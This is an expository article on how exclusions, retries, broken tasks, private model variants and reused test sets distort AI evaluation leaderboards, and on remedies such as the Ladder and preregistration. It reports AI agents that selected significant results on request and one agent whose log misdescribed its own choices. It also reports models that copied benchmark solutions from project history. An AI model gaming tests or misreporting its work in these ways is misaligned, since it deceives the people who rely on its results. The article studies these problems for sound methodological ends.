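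Scoring the refusals along with the other answers did not solve the problem. One common method counts words from a list of biased terms, and a polite refusal contains hardly any. When Kashif and colleagues included refusals from the first set, the bias score for North Koreans fell from 2.16 times the American score to 1.95 times, which made the group that the model refused more often look slightly better treated. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers.

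The filter used to find refusals is also an analysis choice. It searched for phrases such as "I can't", but its first version recognised only straight apostrophes. Twenty refusals of questions about North Koreans used curly ones, so the filter classified them as ordinary answers. In the second set, this error alone would have reduced the ratio of refusals from 1.76 to 1.15. All the refusals came from one model, so we can't infer from this study how often a filter hides a difference.

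A judge can also refuse to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested whether language models give the same verdict when the wording of the instructions changes. On a task about relevance, one Claude Sonnet judge refused about 25% of requests and gave malformed output on 22%, while almost all the other judges refused none. If a dashboard used this judge and dropped the missing verdicts, the judge's refusals and malformed outputs would determine which conversations counted toward the reported results.

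### Retries and provider errors

Retrying unfinished conversations, as one naturally would after an outage, does not remove a bias that comes from the model's behaviour. If model B's long arguments time out, a second attempt at the same question can time out for the same reason. Repeating each conversation until one finishes gives B the same 23.5% as excluding the unfinished ones. Unlike exclusion, though, retrying keeps the mix of questions intact.

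Rerunning tasks after apparent technical errors can give a model extra chances. Suppose a model's true pass rate on a coding tracker is 55%, and the harness misclassifies one in ten failed tasks as technical errors and reruns them. The model's reported pass rate rises to about 57.5%. If this happens with only one of two models that have the same true pass rate, it creates a gap between their reported rates.

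In a newsletter post on the difficulties of benchmarking, Epoch AI describes running the same open models through several providers, the companies that host them. Some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, returned empty answers or cut answers off early, and some responses ran past the ten-minute time limit. The researchers retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining error as a failure, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure the providers. On Epoch AI's own Benchmarking Hub, which is meant to measure models, they normally publish a score only once no errors remain.

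Providers served the newer model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A dashboard that counts every error as a failure may therefore underrate models in their first weeks and later appear to show them improving.

Sometimes tasks are missing because the developer never ran them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. That 4.6-point range is wider than many gaps between leading models.

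### The 27 removed rows

*Did They Nerf Claude?* tracks Claude models by giving them 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. According to its page, it has removed 27 runs from its history. Six early runs used 200 questions instead of 50. The other 21 had some incomplete answers because they hit the weekly usage cap on the maintainer's Claude subscription or the service partially failed.

Removing the six early runs is easier to justify. Anyone can identify them by their number of questions without looking at the score, so removing them is unlikely to favour a particular result. But it discards as many answers as 24 ordinary runs contain. The maintainer could have kept the six runs and shown their smaller margin of error.

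The decision to exclude the 21 incomplete runs is more likely to have depended on their scores, because missing answers lower the score and a low score prompts someone to check the log. The removals are sound if the maintainer checked every run in the same way. If they checked only the low-scoring runs, they removed runs with a small fault and an unlucky score but kept similar runs with a normal score. In an extreme case, removing the lowest tenth of an unchanged model's runs would raise its average by about 1.3 points at a true score of 70%. More seriously, selective removal would discard the lowest scores, which the tracker exists to find.

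The number of runs lost to the cap may also depend on the model, since a version of Claude that writes longer answers uses up the subscription faster. A partial failure of the service matters to a subscriber who wants to know whether Claude worked that day, but not to someone checking whether Anthropic changed the model. The tracker reports how many runs it removed and why, so readers can at least raise these questions.

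### Tasks later judged broken

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark from which MarginLab takes its daily tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%).

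Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. In one task, the instructions showed a line that began with one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if they solved all 531 other tasks, they must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones.

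Removing broken tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X solved 560 of 731 tasks and model Y solved 545, and 200 tasks are later removed as broken. If X had passed 120 of those and Y had passed 90, X solved 440 of the remaining 531 and Y solved 455. X led by 2.1 points before the removal and trails by 2.8 points after it. If the removed tasks really are faulty, the new ranking is better, because the old one partly measured how well the models coped with faulty tests.

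This holds only if the auditor looks for faults regardless of which models passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an earlier audit of a different benchmark, examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Checking the problems a model struggles with is an efficient way to show that a benchmark is unreliable, which was the audit's purpose, but it would be a bad way to choose tasks for removal.

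Checking only one model's failures for faulty tasks can put that model ahead of another with the same score. Suppose two models each solve 400 of 500 tasks, and both fail 60 of the same tasks. An auditor checks only the first model's 100 failures and removes 59 of them as faulty. The first model's score is now 400 of 441, or 90.7%. The second model had solved about 24 of the removed tasks, so its score is now 376 of 441, or 85.3%, more than five points lower.

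The later audit was less exposed to this problem. Its engineers judged each task from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automated analysis. But they reviewed only tasks flagged by a filter that had used models' attempts.

Auditors also disagree about what is wrong with the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post written the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reports an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 tasks chosen at random and therefore without regard to scores. This audit found lenient tests to be a leading fault. In OpenAI's audit, the agents found them in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Removing tasks with lenient tests would tend to lower scores, and removing those with overly strict tests would tend to raise them, so the choice of auditor can affect the result.

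Replacing a whole test can have a larger effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June after finding that some models had copied the solution from a project's history. This was a sound reason to switch tests, but the replacement raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73, although neither product had changed.

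A tracker that compares a model only with its own past is less affected by broken tasks, as long as those tasks stay in the set. If MarginLab's 50 tasks included 15 broken ones, of which Claude Code passed 5, removing them would raise a pass rate of 55% to about 64% even if the model had not changed. To keep its results comparable, MarginLab would have to recalculate its whole history on the remaining 35 tasks, which is possible if it has kept the result of every task.

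### Harnesses and other late choices

A new harness is harder to correct for, because saved answers from the old one cannot show what a model would have done with different tools. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The programming interface can also affect scores. The company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

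The effect is smaller on simpler tests. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on 198 science questions, one of OpenAI's open models scored between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

A dashboard can reasonably run every model in the same plain harness, which makes for a fairer comparison, or run each in the product built for it, which comes closer to showing what the model can do. The choice becomes a problem when a maintainer tries both and then picks the one that gives the more interesting ranking.

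The same applies to many other late decisions. An evaluator can tune a favoured model's settings more carefully than those of its rivals, compare it with a weak competitor, or drop the topics on which the favoured model did badly. Each may have an innocent explanation. Suppose the 100 daily conversations cover ten topics, and the maintainer drops the one on which A compares worst with B, saying its questions were unclear. If the models are equally good, dropping that topic moves the gap by about 3 points in A's favour on average.

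### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now make such late choices themselves. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and let them decide everything else. They ran 4,946 of these analyses with four language models and three datasets, using prompts that ranged from sceptical to openly confirmation-seeking.

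Agents given the most confirmation-seeking prompt declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents given the sceptical one. The gap was largest for data from an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, where the confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often. Because their prompt told them to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, the gap shows how much agents will change their conclusions on request and doesn't measure their default bias.

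An AI auditor excluded 21% of the study's own runs with the sceptical prompt and 57% of those with the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt, so the 34 to 66 points describe only the runs that passed. These unequal exclusions could have distorted the comparison, but Bertran and colleagues also report the p-values from before the screening, and the prompts had a larger effect on those. The auditor therefore seems to have reduced the difference rather than created it.

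Reviewing finished reports catches little of this. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent tried 100 specifications before choosing one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. Agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their 160 reports passed an AI review. Human experts checked 40 of the reports, and a majority accepted 31 of them.

Agreement between AI agents does not show that their analysis is right. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the same stock-market data. On a question about trading volume, 95% of the variation between the agents' estimates came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. It shrank sharply after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, mainly because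 they imitated those reports.

Gao and Xiao then built a system to check how sensitive published research is to such choices. In one of ten management papers, the system judged a subsample invalid because the researchers had selected it using a variable that the treatment could have affected. Dropping conversations from an evaluation because of what the model did in them is the same mistake.

Newer agents may be less influenced by the beliefs they are assigned. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration study from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect of assigned beliefs disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. An ordinary-sounding request still led recent agents to select significant results. When asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" in simulated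 data with no real effects, four agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of datasets.

They propose a correction that relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt:

1. Let the agent choose and report an analysis. Call its p-value u, and save the code.
2. Run the saved code on many random subsamples of the data. Separate those with a p-value of u or less, the favourable ones, from the rest.
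3. Reset the agent, give it subsamples from both groups, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call these rates a₁ for the favourable group and a₀ for the other.
4. Calculate the corrected p-value, u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the agent's choice of analysis does not depend on the result, it chooses that analysis equally often in favourable subsamples and in others, and the p-value stays the same. In one test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but only 32 of 500 others, and adjusting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.030. The agent had written in its log that it was trying other outcomes only as a check on breadth, but its choices still depended on the results.

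In the simulated data with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 repeat runs per dataset. It also made real effects harder to detect. With fewer repeat runs, it detected a moderate effect in 49.5% of datasets, while a test fixed in advance detected it in 78.8%. The correction covers only the agent's choices, so its guarantee doesn't hold if a maintainer rewrites the request after seeing the first answer.

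A dashboard maintainer who finds a gap after trying different exclusions has a simpler option, which is to freeze the code, exclusions included, and apply it to next month's conversations. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen code unchanged on new data with no effect, it gave a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Rerunning the frozen code removes only the part of the gap that came from searching, as with a fresh sample for a chosen prompt. A bias built into the exclusion rule, such as the 2.7-point gap from lost arguments, would appear again.

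### Blind rules and public records

The best way to avoid choosing exclusions to suit the result is to use a rule that cannot depend on the score. On the example dashboard, software could discard a conversation only if the provider's server returned an error before the model's first reply, and then retry it once. It would do this before any grading and apply the same rule to both models. The dashboard would report refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers as a separate category. If a person has to judge a case, such as a task that may be broken, they should not see the models' names or results. Publishing the rule before the data arrive makes it harder to change later.

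An exclusion rule applied without seeing the scores can still bias the results. Software that discards every refusal, for example, would have hidden the unequal treatment that Kashif and colleagues found. The maintainer should therefore also publish the results with and without the exclusions.

*JudgeSense* reports results with and without a rule that excludes any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts. On the task with the largest effect, rewording the instructions reduces agreement by 18.1 points with the rule and 15.8 without it, so the rule enlarges the effect, but the conclusion holds without it. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its later ones, found duplicate rows in its data and reports results under two ways of removing them. The effect was significant for 10 of 12 models under the stricter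 method and for 11 under the other.

The alternative analysis has to be one that could change the main conclusion. *GYROval* checks its exclusions by replacing each missing answer with the most common answer to the same question. In the running example, the most common result for nearly every question would be holding firm, so this method would repeat the first row of the table of 19 unusable conversations and miss the possibility of a tie, which worst-case bounds would reveal.

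A public log of removals lets outsiders check the maintainer's decisions to exclude runs. For each removed run, it should give the date, the model, the reason, the original score and whether the maintainer knew that score when deciding. The removed runs can stay on the chart in grey. For changes to the harness, the log should also give the code version. Epoch AI links each evaluation internally to the exact version that ran it, so its staff can check whether a score changed when the software did. A log can only list runs that the maintainer recorded, so it does not protect against someone who tests a model privately and uploads the result only if it is good.

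## Leaderboards with selective entry and reused tests

A leaderboard can mislead even if its maintainer never stops early, picks a prompt or drops a run, because the companies that submit models also make choices. A company can test many variants in private and publish only the best. It can also submit to the same test repeatedly, using each score to guide the next attempt.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

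Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena and now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that it beats model j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the published scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between the two, ignoring ties.

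In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking. In a sample of contests collected from January to March 2025, the team counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta was testing its 27 in March, just before it released Llama 4, and had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

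That model was not the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version.

### What a company gains by choosing the best

Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from choosing the best of 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from the best of 20 in their main text. The gain depends almost entirely on how much scores are assumed to vary between variants. By the expected-maximum calculation used earlier for prompts, gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires only 27.

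They also ran a small experiment on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. At this precision, a company that publishes the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

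LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated spread was arbitrary and unrelated to actual scores on the site. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 51.6%. It adds that this gain fades to zero as new visitors vote on the released model.

The 11 points appear to reflect only luck. If 50 equally good variants each had 3,000 votes, chance would put the top-scoring one about 14 points above its true score, by a rough calculation that ignores ties. Fresh votes remove this excess, but slowly if the site pools them with the private votes. An excess of 11 points from 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 1 point after 27,000.

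As with a chosen prompt, any real difference between variants remains. LMArena considers this a strength because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find the models people prefer. The argument is sound for a visitor who shares the tastes of Arena's voters, but weaker for a reader who treats the ranking as a fair contest between companies. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants.

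### Unequal access and the rules in 2026

LMArena also denies that private testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted it that April. Any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. By LMArena's count, Cohere itself had nine pre-release tests in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. However, the passage Willison quoted does not mention testing several variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly in future.

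Private variants also give companies data, because a company that runs its own model can see every prompt visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that open models account for 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributes to the study. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% counts only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the study's own estimate to nearly 39%.

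To test whether such data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

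The training more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving general knowledge. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the experiment does not measure a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues reply that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt, so the size of the gain on Arena is unknown.

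LMArena has changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also requires a company that offers early access on the site to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena will not pause or end a public model's test once it has begun.

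Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three, but the 2026 policy contains neither rule. Private testing is common. By May 2025 Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models. Readers still can't tell how many unpublished variants a top-ranked model beat.

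### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

The correction by Xu and colleagues cannot solve this problem, because it needs the results of every candidate. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden variants would make a published lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen assume the least favourable case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, and find the lead that the luckiest variant would exceed only 5% of the time.

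The required lead is 1.64 standard errors for a single entry and would be 2.9 for 27 independent variants. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by luck. Under Yang and Chen's assumptions, 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent ones, and the required lead is between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors.

How closely variants resemble each other depends on how the leaderboard combines its scores. One family was scored on two tests, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The correlation between variants was 0.90 with all questions pooled, but only 0.46 when the two tests were averaged with equal weight. The smaller test contributed 91% of the noise in the average, and the variants agreed much less on it.

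Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. They examined 394 claims that a model is better than the one just below it. Even without allowing for hidden variants, 391 of these claims failed an ordinary significance test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. One of the remaining three is no longer supported if the company tried three or more variants.

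This calculation assumes that the company fixed its set of variants in advance, so it does not cover a company that uses each score to design the next variant.

### How returned scores leak a hidden test

A participant can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions:

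1. Submit 400 sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%, which will be about 200.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is right about 50.6% of the time on average, so it contains a little information about the hidden answers. The majority vote combines this information and scores about 57%, though it would score 50% on any new test. Publishing the luckiest of the 400 sets would give only about 52%, so reusing feedback can inflate a score far more than selection alone.

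A developer who keeps every change that raises the score, and then combines those changes, follows much the same procedure as an attacker, even without intending to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how this can inflate a score, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. An analyst who checked the attributes against the held-out examples, then selected the 500 that looked most useful in training, got a classifier with a reported accuracy of over 63%.

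### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a gatekeeper, Thresholdout, that limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The software calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the software adds random noise, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the results roughly agree.
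4. If they differ by more, the software returns the held-out result with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. An analyst who cannot learn much about individual test items cannot fit a model to their quirks. In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if few of them reveal a discrepancy. In the experiment with random labels, a threshold of 4 percentage points prevented the false 63% result. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method but does not show that its formal guarantee is practical at that sample size.

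The proof allows the initial estimate to come from any source. A company could therefore submit to a leaderboard the score it expects based on its own tests, and the leaderboard would return a different number only if that estimate was clearly wrong.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler and was designed for public competitions. For each participant, the leaderboard does the following:

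1. Score the new submission on the hidden test.
2. Compare the result with the participant's best published score.
3. If it is higher by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and a participant's best published score is 71%. If their next submission scores 71.8%, the leaderboard still shows 71%, and the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. If it scores 72.4%, the leaderboard shows 72%.

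With this margin, a score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes, which limits how much the participant can learn. In the random-answer attack, only about seven of the 400 submissions would set a new record even with no margin, so the attacker would have seven sets to combine instead of 200. With k submissions and n test questions, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which increases very slowly with k.

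They also give a version that computes the margin from the data, as one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it changed only a few places in the top ten. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound. Their evidence that it stops an attack comes from simulations.

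The Ladder hides small real improvements. It also doesn't correct a published record for luck, so a company that submits 27 variants can still benefit from the luckiest one if it clears the margin. Multiple accounts weaken the protection further. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

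### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm

Years of reuse have harmed real benchmarks less than these attacks would suggest. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images.

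The main reason is that improvements on the old test images largely persisted on the new ones, as *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts. If developers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, those improvements should have shrunk or vanished. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) also cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting.

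Blum and Hardt's theory offers one explanation, that researchers who respond only when a new model clearly beats the old record are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* offers another, that tests with many possible answers per question are harder to exploit than yes-or-no tests. The image results are therefore good evidence that reuse need not ruin a ranking when developers pursue one overall score.

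Language models usually get many scores, such as for mathematics, coding, safety and cost. Different weightings of these scores can produce different rankings, so far more submissions can count as an improvement than with a single score. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is best under some weighting, so a leaderboard that reports all such models gives useful feedback on all three.

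Allouah and Duchi prove that adding criteria can remove the Ladder's advantage in the worst case. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the test size must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

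They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission assigned every question at random to one of two existing models, and a majority vote combined the submissions, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. A "false winner" came first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions.

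| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records only (points) | Score gap, task scores (points) | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

These gaps were exceeded in only one trial in ten, so a typical gap was smaller. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi therefore leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. Their result shows that the reassuring record of image benchmarks cannot be assumed to hold for leaderboards with many scores.

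*Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that language models can also memorise test questions that appear in their training data. This inflates even the first submission's score, so neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout prevents it.

### Fresh questions and lost comparisons

Replacing the questions regularly deals with both memorised answers and accumulated feedback. A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training, and what a developer learned from the quirks of last month's test is of little use on this month's. This works only if the new questions don't repeat old ones. Chatbot Arena collects prompts from its visitors every day, yet Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts in their December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January.

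When the questions change, scores from different months no longer measure quite the same thing. Suppose the dashboard in the running example replaces its 100 questions each month, and a model's chance of abandoning its answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An unchanged model's true average will then typically differ by about 2.8 percentage points from one month to the next, however many times the dashboard repeats each question. Models A and B can still be compared within a month if they receive the same questions.

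Keeping half of the questions from one month to the next would reduce the 2.8 points to 2.0. Comparing results on the shared questions alone would eliminate this source of error but use only half the conversations. Developers can also keep tuning against the shared questions, so the maintainer has to retire them eventually. Running older models on the new questions avoids this compromise as long as providers keep those models available.

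The mix of prompts on Arena also changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that left the site in 2023 keeps a score based largely on English prompts. Singh and colleagues showed how this can distort a ranking by simulating four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Removing one model at the halfway point changed the order of the remaining models, because the old results no longer reflected their strengths on the new mix. By their count, Arena had stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but listed only 47 as retired. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises to publish a list of all retired models.

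Arena made another such change in May 2026, when it began counting votes from contests that interrupt an ordinary chat with a single model. The new votes involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. They also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so Arena adjusted its score calculation for both biases. It then gradually added votes of the same kind going back to March, so a model's score could move that summer without any change in the model or in how people judged it.

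## Preregistration for a dashboard that keeps changing

Preregistration is a public, time-stamped commitment to a plan, made before the data exist. The plan can cover the stopping rule, the prompts, the exclusions and the list of models. This suits a study that collects one batch of data and then ends, but a dashboard has no end date, and its maintainer can query the models at any time.

### Why the usual form fits poorly

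A psychologist who registers a plan in March cannot already know how April's participants will behave. But the maintainer in the running example can hold 3,000 conversations with each model tonight, study the results, and register a plan for those same conversations tomorrow. Or the maintainer can register first, repeat the planned test in private until a result is significant, and publish that result. With two equal models, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one significant result. The time stamp shows when the maintainer wrote the plan, but not what they had already seen or how many attempts followed.

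Trying out prompts before registration does little harm if the maintainer runs the registered test on a fresh sample and states in the plan how many prompts they tried.

A preregistration plan normally names a sample size and a final analysis, which is difficult for a dashboard with no end date. Providers retire models, maintainers repair faulty tasks, and new models arrive every few weeks, so a plan that forbade every change would soon be obsolete.

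### Vaccaro's template field by field

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. The right-hand column below shows what the maintainer of the example dashboard might write.

| Field | What the researcher commits to | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, sampling settings, limits on length, time and retries, access date | The provider's full version name for A and B, default sampling |
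| Prompt | The complete wording, including system message and examples | The full text, attached as a file |
| Pilot history | Number of prompts tried, models tested, influence of early results on the hypothesis | Ten prompts tried, and this one gave the largest gap |
| Main analysis | Outcome, test and threshold, kept apart from exploratory analyses | Gap in abandoned answers, p < 0.05, after 3,000 conversations each |
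| Judge | The judge model's version and instructions, and what happens if it refuses | A person labels any conversation that the judge refuses |
| Refusals and failures | Whether to exclude, retry, fill in or count separately | Separate category, with one retry after a server error |
| Robustness | Every variant to be tested, with all results reported | Four more wordings, all published |
| Stages | Rules for moving from one stage to the next | See below |
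| Openness | Where outputs and code will be, and a statement that data collection has not begun | Public archive, signed statement |

The model field requires more than a name because providers can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses software that compares the version name returned with every answer to the registered one, and stops if they differ. This catches an announced replacement but not a silent change. It would also have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which were in the software around the model. A maintainer who tests a product like Claude Code should therefore register the product's version too.

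Developing a prompt is a normal part of designing an experiment, so Vaccaro does not treat a long pilot history as misconduct. Readers can use the history to allow for the winner's curse when they judge the result.

The field for refusals works only if the entry leaves no room for choice. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) gives an example from clinical trials, where investigators may promise to handle missing data by "multiple imputation" (filling the gaps with several sets of plausible values). Because there are many ways to do this, they can still try several and keep the most favourable result. "We will exclude invalid conversations" has the same weakness. A useful check is whether two programmers who see only the plan and the raw data would calculate the same number. The maintainer can also register worst-case bounds as part of the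 result.

The field for stages lets researchers plan how they will respond to early results. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher writes two rules before running a pilot. If accuracy is below 20%, the researcher gives the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, the researcher switches to harder items from a backup set. This is the most useful field for a dashboard because a maintainer can register in advance how the page will change after an alarm.

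The signed statement is the weakest part, because nobody can verify it. Vaccaro concedes that it guarantees nothing, but expects it to increase the damage to a researcher's reputation if they are caught.

### The one-dollar objection

Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate economic behaviour, argued in 2023 that preregistration helps with traditional experiments because each is expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can afford to keep searching for a favourable result. Vaccaro also points to systematic reviews. Re-analysing published studies costs next to nothing, yet researchers widely accept PROSPERO, a registry where reviewers commit in advance to which studies they will include.

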